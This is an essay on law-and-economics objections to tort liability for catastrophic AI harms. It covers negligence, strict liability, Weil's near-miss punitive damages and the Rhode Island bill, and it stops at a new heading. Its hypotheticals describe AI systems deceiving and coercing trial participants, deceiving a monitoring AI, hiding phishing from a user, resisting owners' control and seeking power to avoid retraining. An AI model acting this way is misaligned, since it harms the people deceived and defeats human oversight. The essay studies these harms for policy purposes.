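# Objections from law and economics to liability for AI catastrophes, and the replies

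## How liability is meant to prevent accidents

Tort liability is the duty, enforced by private lawsuit, to pay for harm wrongly or dangerously caused to others. Each American state has its own tort law, made mostly by judges, case by case, and it applies to new technologies without new legislation. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, it therefore already applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

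Some legal scholars also want the threat of lawsuits to deter developers from risking a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths from a model that helps someone build a weapon. Critics answer that lawsuits cannot do this when the harm has never happened before, no company could pay for it, and it may be impossible to trace.

Liability applies after harm occurs (ex post), whereas licences, safety standards and inspections apply before it (ex ante). Liability can still prevent harm, provided that whoever might cause it expects to have to pay for it. Economists identified the conditions for this decades ago, and most objections to liability for AI catastrophes amount to denying that one of those conditions holds.

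### What a plaintiff has to prove

A man is walking his dog in a park when it bites a jogger. She needs surgery and misses a month of work. To win an ordinary negligence suit, she must prove duty, breach, causation and damages. Duty is easy to prove here, since people owe reasonable care to anyone their activities foreseeably endanger. Breach means that the owner fell short of that care, perhaps by letting an excitable dog run loose. Causation means that this lapse led to the injury. If the dog would have reached her even on a leash, the missing leash did not cause the bite. Damages are the loss itself. Negligence law routinely compensates bodily injury, but it compensates fright alone or financial loss alone only in narrow circumstances.

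If she wins, the owner pays compensatory damages for her medical bills, lost wages and pain. If he knew the dog had already mauled two people and let it loose anyway, a court may add punitive damages, which is money beyond her loss, for his reckless indifference to other people's safety.

Under strict liability, the jogger doesn't have to prove that the owner was careless. He pays for the bite even if he kept the dog on a short leash and took every sensible precaution, though she must still prove that the dog bit her and how much harm it did. American courts reserve this rule for a few categories. The owner of a pet tiger, an example that Weil uses alongside dynamite in *Your AI Breaks It?*, pays however careful he was. Blasting is covered as an abnormally dangerous activity, meaning one that is uncommon and leaves a serious risk even when everyone takes care. The economist Steven Shavell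 (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts should apply strict liability to common dangerous activities too.

Now suppose that the dog was on a leash and the clip snapped. Under products liability, the jogger can sue the company that sold the leash. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*, she generally has to prove that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective at the time of sale, and that the defect caused her injury. She does not have to prove carelessness. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe this regime, which lawyers often call strict, as a mixture of standards, some close to negligence, that varies a good deal from state to state.

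The law is less settled for AI developers than for dog owners. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to developers today, because no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. The first large batch of suits over general-purpose models includes many claims that a chatbot contributed to a suicide or a killing. These harms are far smaller than a catastrophe, but the elements of negligence also apply to larger harms. In one hypothetical case from van der Merwe and colleagues, a company's researchers test a model by asking it to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. The weak containment would be the breach, and the damage to the machines would be the loss.

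### The price of care

The economic theory of accidents grew out of work by Guido Calabresi in the 1960s and Richard Posner in the 1970s. In the theory, a potential injurer spends x on care, which reduces the probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm H. Society bears both the cost of care and the expected harm, so the aim is to minimise their sum, x + p(x)H, rather than the number of accidents. For example, always keeping a dog indoors would prevent it from biting joggers, but few people would think that worthwhile.

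Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, works the model through with a harm of 100 and three levels of care. The table puts his figures on a dog walk. (A 15% chance of a bite on every walk makes this a truly awful dog. The numbers are there for the arithmetic.)

| Care on each walk | Cost of care, x | Chance of a bite, p(x) | Expected harm, p(x)H | Total cost to society | Owner's cost under strict liability | Owner's cost under negligence |
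|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leash | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Leash | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 13 | 3 |
| Leash and muzzle | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 14 | 6 |

The leash alone is best for society, at a total cost of 13. With no liability, the owner would skip it, because he would pay for the leash but not for the bites. Under strict liability he pays for every bite, so his costs are the same as society's, and he buys the leash because 13 is less than 15 or 14. Under negligence he pays for bites only if he took less than due care. If the court defines due care as using a leash, going without one costs him 15 and using one costs him 3. He has no reason to buy the muzzle, because the leash already frees him from liability.

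The result does not depend on these figures. Let x* be the level of care that minimises the total of spending on care, x, and expected harm, p(x)H. Under strict liability the injurer bears this whole total, so he picks x*. Under negligence he will not spend more than x*, since x* already protects him from liability. If he spends less, he has to pay for the harm, and his expected cost is at least x* + p(x*)H, which is more than x*. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) credits the first proof to a 1973 article by John Brown.

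The best-known answer to how a court should find x* comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge called the Anna C had broken loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker's propeller and sunk with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had gone ashore the evening before. Had he been aboard, he could have called for help, and two nearby tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the injury (L) and the burden of precautions (B), and that failing to take a precaution is negligent when B is less than P times L. The court held that, in a crowded wartime harbour, the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight.

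By the same test, leaving the leash at home is negligent, because it costs 3 and cuts the expected harm by 5. Adding the muzzle costs another 3 but cuts the expected harm by only 2, so leaving it off is not negligent. Hand had no such figures for the harbour. Shavell claims that courts weigh risk against the trouble of avoiding it, mostly by a felt sense of fairness rather than by calculation, and reach roughly the result that calculation would give.

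Under strict liability, a court needs to measure only the harm, while under negligence it must also determine how much care the defendant took and how much would have been right, which requires some knowledge of p(x). Strict liability also gives a dog's owner a reason to take precautions that no court can observe, such as watching the dog closely, because he saves money whenever they work.

### Care levels and activity levels

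So far the two rules produce the same behaviour. They differ in their effect on the activity level, which is how much of the risky thing people do, rather than the care level, which is how carefully they do it. Shavell (1980) introduced the distinction in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, and the figures in his later textbook show why it matters. The owner uses a leash on every walk, so each walk costs 3 in care and 10 in expected bites. He enjoys the first walk of the day a great deal and the fourth hardly at all.

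| Walks | Owner's total benefit | Benefit less care and expected harm | Benefit less care only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 27 | 37 |
| 2 | 60 | 34 | 54 |
| 3 | 69 | 30 | 60 |
| 4 | 71 | 19 | 59 |

Two walks are best for society. A strictly liable owner pays for the bites, so the third column shows his own payoff and he stops at two. An owner under the negligence rule who leashes his dog owes nothing, so the last column shows his payoff and he takes three. The third walk is worth 9 to him and costs him 3, but it causes an expected harm of 10 to strangers. If z walks give a benefit of b(z), the strictly liable owner keeps adding walks until the benefit of one more falls to x* + p(x*)H, whereas the owner under negligence continues until it falls to x*.

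The gap between them is p(x*)H, the harm expected even with proper care. It is trivial for mowing a lawn but large for blasting, and this is the economic case for treating abnormally dangerous activities differently.

Legal scholars disagree about whether frontier AI belongs in the same category as blasting. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, is the leading advocate of strict liability for AI developers. His *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, argues that courts deciding negligence only look for a precaution the defendant should have taken. On this view, if a model does something that current science can neither predict nor prevent, there was no such precaution, and the developer is not liable for negligence. Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, thinks this gets the doctrine wrong, because releasing a model with a large remaining risk can itself be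 careless. He cites Lord Reid's remark in a 1951 English case that if a ground is too dangerous for cricket, nobody should play cricket there. He also cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone. He adds that juries get broad instructions about what a reasonably careful person would do and are not told about the economists' distinction.

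These precedents show that a court can rule that a model should not have been released at all, but they are less useful for limiting how many models a company trains. If a release was reasonable on balance but still left some risk to the public, the developer is not liable under negligence for harm from that remaining risk. A company deciding whether to train one such model or five therefore has no legal reason to take that risk into account. A court could in principle rule on how many is too many, but Shavell suggests that courts leave activity levels out of the negligence standard because they would struggle to work out the right level. Weil's argument therefore holds, but more narrowly than he states it.

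### What the model assumes

Trout (2025) stresses in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that proofs of this kind hold in an idealised world where everyone is rational and fully informed and the courts work as intended. Four of the model's assumptions matter most for AI, and small changes to the dog-walking figures show how much difference each one makes.

The model assumes that victims can trace the harm. If only half of all bites can be traced to the owner, then under strict liability going without a leash costs him 7.5 and using one costs him 8, so he won't use one. Under negligence he still would, because going without costs him 7.5 and using one costs him 3. Objections about causation challenge the assumption that harm can be traced. The victim of a bank fraud, for example, may never learn that the thief used an AI system, let alone which one.

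Deterrence through liability assumes that the injurer can pay. If an accident would cause a loss of 100, an owner with only 50 has the same expected liability as one who can pay in full but whom victims catch only half the time. A defendant who can't pay the full damages is judgment-proof, and critics say every developer would be judgment-proof after a catastrophe. They add that the risk is uninsurable because no insurer could cover the loss either.

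A negligence rule works as intended only if courts estimate costs and risks correctly. After seeing photographs of the bite, jurors may decide that any sensible person would have used a muzzle. An owner who expects that verdict will buy one, because the muzzle costs him 6 and using the leash alone would cost him 13. The total cost to society is then 14 instead of 13. Critics cite hindsight bias as a source of such errors. This is the tendency to judge an event as having been more foreseeable once it is known to have happened.

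It also assumes that the injurer receives the benefits it creates. Suppose that each walk also scares off burglars, which is worth 5 to the neighbours. The third walk now yields 14 in all and costs 13, so the owner ought to take it. A strictly liable owner still stops at two, while an owner under the negligence rule takes the right number. A benefit of this kind is an externality, just as an uncompensated bite is, and Ramakrishnan rests much of his case for negligence on the claim that AI models produce such benefits on a large scale. The objection that liability would suppress innovation starts from the same claim.

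Every calculation above assumes that somebody knows p(x). For dog bites, hospital records provide an estimate, and Hand could look back over a string of decisions about unattended vessels that began in 1843. An AI catastrophe is a speculative risk, meaning that there is no record of past events from which to compute a frequency. A speculative risk need not be unlikely. Death by lightning is very unlikely but not speculative, whereas a rocket of a new design may well fail on its first flight, and engineers have to judge the odds without any record of its flights. Developers choosing precautions against a speculative risk, juries judging those precautions and insurers setting premiums must also judge the odds without a record.

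### The main participants

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes applying strict liability, making punitive damages much easier to obtain and requiring developers to carry insurance, though he accepts that other policies would need to fill some gaps. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, but considers it inadequate alone and in some ways perverse, because the threat of suits discourages companies from looking for dangers in their own models. He thinks ex ante regulation is urgently needed. He had already argued, with van der Merwe and Anderljung, that tort law should play a supporting role.

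Both sides can cite Shavell, because he also analysed the conditions under which liability does worse than regulation. Trout believes that insurers could make developers more careful if the government designed a compulsory scheme well. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although it did not fund the research. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied insurance against cyberattacks, stress the limits of both liability and insurance in making AI safe. Dean Ball has proposed a system of private governance for frontier AI.

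## Strict liability and punitive damages for near misses

A developer that can raise only $10 billion loses the same $10 billion in compensatory damages whether its model does $20 billion of damage or $20 trillion. After a bad enough disaster there may be no working courts, and after human extinction nobody would be left to bring a suit. Weil proposes collecting damages earlier, from near misses, which he also calls warning shots, where a model does modest harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more.

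Weil set out the idea in a January 2024 draft, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which is now forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review* as *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. The main parts of his proposal are strict liability, punitive damages without proof of malice, and insurance requirements that grow as models become more dangerous. These parts were still the same in a talk he gave at Harvard in February 2026, which the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) summarises. The 2024 draft also proposed smaller changes, such as sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund instead of to the plaintiffs.

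A milder version of the same package appears in *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a report on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, where Weil is a senior fellow. This version would limit strict liability to some AI harms and might relax the rules for technologies that are demonstrably safer, such as future self-driving cars.

The foundation Open Philanthropy funded some of Weil's research. Its *Touro College University System AI Governance Legal Research* records a grant of $19,783 to his university, under a programme on risks from advanced AI. According to Touro Law's *Faculty Spotlight Gabriel Weil*, the money paid for a research assistant, travel and other expenses. Weil came to the subject through a summer fellowship that pairs academics with AI safety mentors, and he now sits on the board of Principles of Intelligence, which runs the fellowship.

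### Strict liability and the Rhode Island bill

Under the first part of the proposal, courts would treat training and deploying models with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable goals as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. Renee Henson, another law professor, has separately argued for putting AI in that category. In episode 28 of the podcast AXRP (2024), Weil told the host, Daniel Filan, that this would be a fairly modest change for judges to make, because they would only be adding to an existing category. He doesn't expect them to do so unprompted, since they would first have to be persuaded that the danger is real.

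Often one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells it. Under Weil's proposal, each company whose own step was abnormally dangerous would be strictly liable, and the others would be liable only for negligence. Some states would let the victim collect the full damages from any one of the liable companies and leave the companies to divide the cost among themselves.

Rhode Island's legislature has considered a version of strict liability for developers in Senate Bill 358. Weil (2025), who helped design the bill, explains it in *The Case for AI Liability* with the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this from the user. The user has not been careless, and the victims may be unable to show that the developer was, so current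 law might not make anyone pay.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025) presents the Senate bill and its House companion, H 5224, as a single proposal. The text of the House version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million, along with copies and adapted versions of them. A developer would be strictly liable to an injured person other than the user on two conditions:

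- The model caused the injury by conduct that would amount to negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a sane adult had done it.
- Neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended that conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

Some torts depend on the wrongdoer's state of mind, which is a difficult test to apply to software. The bill would have courts presume that a model had whatever state of mind they would infer from the same conduct in a person, though the developer could try to rebut this. The developer would not be strictly liable if it showed that the model met the standard of care for humans doing the same job, or if the model merely failed at its task without doing anything that would be wrongful in a human.

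This is much narrower than the rule for blasting, because a Rhode Island plaintiff would have to show that the model misbehaved by human standards. It is closer to the rule for employers, under which an employer is liable for an employee's negligence on the job no matter how carefully it chose and supervised that employee.

The bill also left out the rest of Weil's programme. It did not require insurance and had no provision for punitive damages, so a plaintiff seeking them would still have needed to prove malice or recklessness. The bill would have closed the gap in the phishing example but done little about harms too large for a defendant to pay for.

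The Rhode Island bill didn't pass. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025), which represents 6,280 businesses, wrote in February 2025 to oppose the House version. BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025) shows that a committee held the Senate version for further study on 18 March, and lists it as dead from 20 June.

A successor, H 8052, followed in the House in February 2026. The new bill, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), drops the size threshold and protects users as well as bystanders. But it also makes the two defences absolute, so they would defeat claims under the existing common law too. Suppose a developer trained a model carelessly, but the model's conduct in a particular case was no worse than a reasonable person's. Today a victim could try an ordinary negligence suit. H 8052 would give the developer a complete defence to it, and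 in that respect would leave developers better off than they are now. A committee also held this bill for further study, on 26 March 2026, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

### Punitive damages without malice

Economists have an argument for punitive damages that does not depend on how blameworthy the defendant is. The dog owner skips the leash because victims trace him only half the time. If courts double the damages whenever a victim finds him, his costs go back to 15 without the leash and 13 with it, so he buys the leash. More generally, someone who pays for only a fraction f of the harm he causes should pay 1/f times the harm in each case that reaches court. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in the 1990s for setting punitive damages this way.

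American courts have not taken Polinsky and Shavell's advice, and still require malice or recklessness for punitive damages. Weil told AXRP that recklessness means conduct worse than what even a normal unreasonable person would do. He concedes that if courts ignored Polinsky and Shavell, they will probably ignore him too. For his proposal to work, state courts would have to drop the requirement, and the US Supreme Court would have to accept the resulting awards under its constitutional limits on punitive damages.

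A statute is the more promising route. It would also work sooner, because developers are deterred once they expect to pay, and a legislature can announce a rule before anyone is hurt, whereas a court has to wait for a case.

Weil extends the economists' argument to catastrophes that have not happened. The dog owner's unpunished bites are just like the bites that reach court, whereas Weil would have the court award damages for a possible catastrophe in a case about a much smaller harm.

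In his standard example, a company has an AI system run a clinical trial of a risky drug, and the system can't recruit enough volunteers honestly. Instead of reporting this, it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It also deceives a weaker but more trusted AI system that monitors it. The drug makes the participants seriously ill, and they sue.

This system was misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals or used methods that its developers and users did not intend. It revealed this in a way that was fairly harmless compared with what Weil has in mind. Perhaps its only goal was to finish the trial, or it was bad at planning ahead. Its deployers could not have counted on either limitation. A more patient system with larger goals might have behaved well until it could do far more damage.

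In the numerical version of the example, from Weil's article in *Lawfare*, 100 participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, so compensatory damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm from that risk is 0.2% of $1 trillion, or $2 billion, which Weil would add as punitive damages. Each participant would then receive $20 million on top of the $100,000. It is very uncertain whether a jury could arrive at a figure like 0.2%.

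### The formula

Weil gives the general rule in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. Each plaintiff's punitive damages are

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- **S** is the punitive damages that one plaintiff receives.
- **N** is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, as a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated it when the developer trained or deployed the model.
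- **CP** is this plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- **CT** is the total compensable harm from the developer's conduct.
- **EP** is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's kind of injury, meaning how far precautions against the injury also reduce the chance of a catastrophe. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
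- **EA** is the average of that elasticity over all the compensable harms.

N is the total punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen. CP/CT divides that total among plaintiffs according to how badly each was hurt, and EP/EA gives a larger share to plaintiffs whose injuries are more closely connected with the large risk. In the clinical trial, N is $2 billion and each participant suffered a hundredth of the harm. There is only one kind of injury, so EP/EA is 1. Each participant therefore gets $20 million.

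Somebody also has to decide which harms are too large to compensate and so belong in N. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies are usually capped at around $10 billion, though he assumed a limit of $1 trillion in his paper. He would start with a low threshold and let a company raise it by showing that it can buy more insurance.

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed something similar, with a much simpler formula, in *Foom Liability* (2023). "Foom" is slang for an AI system that improves itself so quickly that it escapes its owners' control. Hanson thinks this less likely than many people do, and wanted a policy that would help a great deal if the danger is real and cost little if it isn't. He too would use strict liability and compulsory insurance, but the developer would owe (M + H) × F^n. H is the harm to the victims. M and F are constants for legislators to choose, with M above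 zero so that even a nearly harmless incident costs something. The exponent n is the number of conditions, from a list of eight, that contributed to the harm. The list covers an AI system that:

- was improving itself
- was acting as an agent
- could do a wide range of tasks
- practised intentional deception
- had negligent owners monitoring it
- had undergone a large change in its values
- fought its owners for control of itself
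- stole other people's property

A jury can tick boxes more easily than it can estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The trouble is that each ticked box multiplies the damages by F. Hanson suggests no values, but suppose that M is $10 million and F is 5. In the clinical trial, H is $10 million. If the jury ticks agency, deception and negligent monitoring, the developer owes $20 million × 5³, or $2.5 billion. If it decides that running a trial also counts as a wide range of tasks, the developer owes $12.5 billion.

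In a related complaint on the AXRP podcast, Weil says that many of the conditions are matters of degree and that he sees no reason to weight them equally. He prefers a rough estimate of the right quantity to an accurate measurement of the wrong one, but he would welcome a simpler formula if someone found one that tracked the risk.

### If the near miss might not happen

Weil wants the damages developers expect to pay to roughly equal the harm they expect to cause. His $2 billion award achieves this only if the near miss was bound to happen. The following calculation is not his, but it uses his figures. Suppose that at deployment there was a 10% chance that the system would recruit patients by deceit and a 90% chance that the trial would go smoothly. A 10% chance of paying $2 billion costs the developer $200 million on average, a tenth of the expected catastrophic harm.

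The shortfall comes from an ambiguity in CT. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* defines it as the total *expected* compensable harm, but a few paragraphs later treats it as the harm the system has actually done. The $2 billion award uses the actual harm of $10 million, but the expected harm at deployment was $1 million. Using $1 million instead raises each participant's CP/CT from a hundredth to a tenth, so each receives $200 million and the total is $20 billion. A 10% chance of paying $20 billion costs $2 billion on average, so the developer again bears the full expected harm.

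Weil's other remarks support both readings. He told AXRP that his scheme needs a high probability of at least one near miss for each dangerous system, which is the condition under which awards based on actual harm are large enough. In the *Noema* article with the pet tiger, though, he spreads the cost of a catastrophe over the number of near misses expected per catastrophe, which amounts to using expected harm. Only the expected-harm reading achieves his stated aim, but it leads to an award 2,000 times the victims' actual loss. Such an award would be very hard to defend to a judge and may be more than the developer has.

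The next table extends the calculation to other probabilities. In the last column, the developer and its insurer can pay no more than $10 billion between them.

| Chance of a near miss | Award based on actual harm | Expected payment | Award based on expected harm | Expected payment, if paid in full | Expected payment, with a $10 billion limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
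| 20% | $2 billion | $400 million | $10 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 10% | $2 billion | $200 million | $20 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| 1% | $2 billion | $20 million | $200 billion | $2 billion | $100 million |

The problem of the developer that can't pay returns in the last column. Weil's scheme collects damages for near misses instead of for the catastrophe, but the rarer the near miss, the larger the damages, and eventually they exceed what anyone can pay. Under Weil's original limit of $1 trillion, even the $200 billion award in the bottom row would be payable, so the result depends heavily on how much developers and insurers can actually pay.

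### How many near misses to expect

Weil's rule of thumb is that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover catastrophes up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If there are only ten, the damages probably won't deter the most extreme risks.

The rule follows from the same arithmetic. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe, L the harm it would do, q the chance of a near miss, and A the most that the developer and its insurer can pay. The expected catastrophic harm is pL, so the award has to be pL/q. The developer can pay it only if pL/q is no more than A, so L can be at most A × (q/p). The fraction q/p, the number of near misses per catastrophe, is 50 in the clinical trial with a 10% chance of a near miss. With a limit of $10 billion, the scheme can handle a catastrophe of up to $500 billion, half the size of the one in the example.

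At 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, the same $10 billion would cover $10 trillion of harm. That is about a million deaths at $10 million each, the figure Filan gives for the value American regulators put on a life. Extinction is out of reach. Eight billion deaths at that price come to $80 quadrillion, so a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, which is another of Weil's examples, has an expected harm of $80 billion. The award would be eight times the limit even if a near miss were certain. (This ignores everyone who would have been born later.)

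Hanson expects near misses to be common because his worst case requires a long series of things to go wrong. The system has to make a huge and secret advance, change its values, hide this from its owners, and then resist them successfully. He thinks it plausible that for each story in which all of this happens, there are many in which the system tries to hide its plans and fails, or escapes but cannot do much.

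The stories are not equally likely, although this is a reasonable way to count them. The failures Hanson describes are mostly failures of competence, and they should become less common as systems improve. Filan raised the difficulty with Weil on AXRP, saying that a near miss requires a system nasty enough to do something seriously wrong but not good enough to get away with it.

Weil answered that a capable system might still get caught. It might have short-sighted goals, like the system running the drug trial, which would have no reason to hide once the trial was over. Or it might bid for power too early because it expects its developers to retrain it if it waits. He added that even if one system would produce no near misses, a slightly different version probably would. Developers can't be sure which version they have, so they still have a reason to be careful.

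These are decent reasons to expect some near misses, but they don't show that there would be 50 or 1,000 for every catastrophe. Weil told Filan that he doesn't know how the probabilities of small and large harms are related, and that other policies would have to deal with any danger that is likely to come without warning. In *Noema* he suggests that for such dangers regulators might have to approve models before release, as they do with drugs.

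Some incidents that look like warnings will be no use to the scheme. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites a brief by a United Nations scientific panel that treats an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as evidence about the risk of losing control of AI. Such an incident can lead to punitive damages only if it also does somebody the kind of harm that tort law compensates. If a developer catches its model plotting in a test, that may be a serious warning that gives nobody grounds to sue.

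### Suppressing the small failures

A developer could also make near misses rarer on purpose. A developer that had read about the drug trial could add a filter that checks recruitment emails for lies. The filter would protect patients, but the model would be just as likely to deceive people about anything else. Weil told AXRP he worries that developers might eliminate all the harms that could get them sued without reducing the catastrophic risk.

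These calculations of the incentive use the same figures as before and, again, are not Weil's. The developer starts with a 10% chance of a near miss and a 0.2% chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe. It can buy a patch that cuts the chance of a near miss to 1% without changing the chance of the catastrophe, or a repair that halves the chance of the catastrophe without changing the chance of a near miss. The repair is worth $1 billion to society. The patch is worth less than $1 million on average, because it prevents some injuries to patients. The table shows how much each would save the developer in expected punitive damages.

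| How the court sets the award | Saving from the patch | Saving from the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | $180 million | $100 million |
| Expected harm, paid in full | $0 | $1 billion |
| Expected harm, with a $10 billion limit | $900 million | $0 |

In the middle row, the scheme works as Weil intends. Patching makes a near miss less likely but raises the award in proportion, so the developer gains nothing by it. In the top row, the developer does better to patch than to repair. The bottom row is worse still, because the developer would go bankrupt after a near miss whether it owed $20 billion or $10 billion. The repair therefore saves it nothing, and it can reduce its expected payments only by preventing the near miss.

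Weil included the elasticities so that, when a system causes several kinds of harm, punitive damages don't apply to those the developer can prevent without making its model safer. Suppose half of the harm in the trial came from arithmetical mistakes about doses and half from deception. Fixing the arithmetic doesn't reduce the catastrophic risk, so the elasticity for those mistakes is 0. If the elasticity for deception is 0.8, the average is 0.4, and EP/EA is 0 for the patients who got the wrong dose and 2 for those the system deceived. The whole $2 billion goes to the deceived patients, and the developer can't reduce it by fixing the arithmetic.

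But the formula uses only the ratio of the two elasticities. If deception is the only kind of harm, EP equals EA and the ratio is 1, whether the elasticity is 0.8 or 0.01. The adjustment therefore has no effect when all of a system's likely near misses are equally easy to patch, as they are in the table.

Another difficulty is that the elasticity depends on which precaution the jury considers. Honesty training would prevent the deception and much else, so it implies a high elasticity, while the email filter implies an elasticity close to zero. If the jury considers honesty training, it will award punitive damages for the deception, but the developer can avoid them by using the filter. If it considers the filter, it will award them for some other harm, or for none.

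Weil accepts in *Lawfare* that the cheapest ways to prevent small harms may not reduce the large risk in proportion, and that other policies might then be needed, but he sees no strong reason to think this likely. The table gives less reason for optimism, at least about a developer that could not pay the award in full. Such a developer would choose the patch even if it cost as much as the repair, and a filter on outgoing email is surely cheaper than finding out how to make a model honest.

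## Proving causation and the incentive not to investigate

A near miss leads to damages only if a victim can prove what caused the harm. She has to show but-for cause, meaning the harm would not have happened if the defendant had behaved properly. She also has to show proximate cause, which *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) treats as a question of whether the harm was a foreseeable consequence of the defendant's conduct. Suppose a dog bite makes a jogger miss her bus, and the bus she takes instead crashes. She would not have been on that bus but for the bite, yet no court would make the dog's owner pay for the crash.

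### Tracing a computer worm

Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company that releases a powerful model without evaluating how people might misuse it or adding reasonable safeguards. Within months, a criminal uses it to develop a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. They stipulate that the criminal could not have developed the worm without the model, or if the company had added reasonable safeguards, which establishes but-for causation. A real plaintiff, such as a clinic owner whose records the worm wiped, would have to prove this.

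The victim of a computer worm may never find out that the criminal used AI to write it, since a worm written by a model can look much like one written by hand. Even if the police find out, she still needs to know which model it was. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can log what people do with it. But if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that define the model, anyone can run a copy in private, and the developer has no log of that use.

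Another company may also have trained the model further for its own purposes and removed its refusals in the process. The developer will then argue that its own safeguards would not have survived. It may add that the criminal could have got the same help from a rival's model. Applied literally, the but-for test would then excuse whichever developer the clinic sued, because each could blame the other's model. Courts have rejected that result when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. They may be less willing to extend that exception to a case involving a model the criminal never used.

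The clinic must also show that the developer's carelessness, and not only its model, caused the loss, a requirement scholars call tortious-aspect causation. A missing safeguard matters only if it would have stopped this criminal, who might have found a way round it. Weil, whose argument Ramakrishnan sets out, considers this requirement a serious obstacle. If the developer's fault was too little testing, the plaintiff has to show that more testing would have led the developer to withhold or change the model, which is hard when nobody can trace a failure through the model's inner workings. Weil concludes that developers should be strictly liable, so that plaintiffs don't have to prove that carelessness caused the harm.

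Strict liability would spare the clinic the argument about safeguards. But the clinic would still have to identify the model and show that it made a difference. (The Rhode Island bill would not have helped here, since it excluded harms that the user intended.)

### How courts relax the burden of proof

Ramakrishnan replies that judges already make causation easier to prove when the ordinary rules would defeat a whole category of deserving plaintiffs. For example, if a company fails to warn of a danger, the victim can rarely prove she would have obeyed a warning, so many courts presume she would have.

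In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a hospital prescribed a woman twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. The normal dose might also have caused the disease, so it was hard to show that the overdose had. Judge Guido Calabresi, an accident theorist, wrote that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

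The court was even more generous in *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962). A sailor fell overboard, and by the time the crew noticed he was missing, nobody had seen him for more than five hours. The captain did not go back for him. The sailor may well have been dead already, but the court ordered full damages.

A jury could reason the same way about the worm. Safeguards exist to prevent this kind of misuse, the developer left them out, and the misuse happened. Juries usually return a single verdict on the whole case, so strong evidence of carelessness can make up for weak evidence of causation. Ramakrishnan points out that this leniency about causation depends on the carelessness. Under strict liability, judges might still weigh carelessness without saying so, or they might dismiss more cases where causation is uncertain.

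These precedents are a good answer to Weil, but they don't help the clinic identify the model, because in those cases everyone knew who had prescribed the drug and whose ship it was.

Some scholars have worried more about the opacity of the models. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin argued in 2019 that suits over self-driving cars would become expensive contests about obscure engineering failures. Abraham now sounds more optimistic. In *Untangling AI Liability*, dated February 2026, he and Sharkey argue that courts can handle most of these cases with existing standards or slight changes to them. A court doesn't need to know how a model reached its output to decide whether a company acted reasonably, a design was defective or a chatbot defamed someone. They would apply negligence to some uses of AI and products liability, strict liability or special legislation to others, depending on the setting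 and the kind of harm.

Ramakrishnan also thinks the worry is exaggerated. Courts judge carmakers by their policies and accident rates, and they judge drivers without understanding how the brain works. He proposes a malfunction doctrine for cases where a model does something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a human did it. The victim could then take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. This would help plaintiffs who can't find an expert witness. Such witnesses can be hard to find because many outside experts used to work for the developers, may still own shares in them, or need their cooperation to test new models.

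Both proposals make it easier to prove that a developer was at fault. The clinic's main difficulty is a lack of records, and neither proposal would supply them.

### When someone else commits the crime

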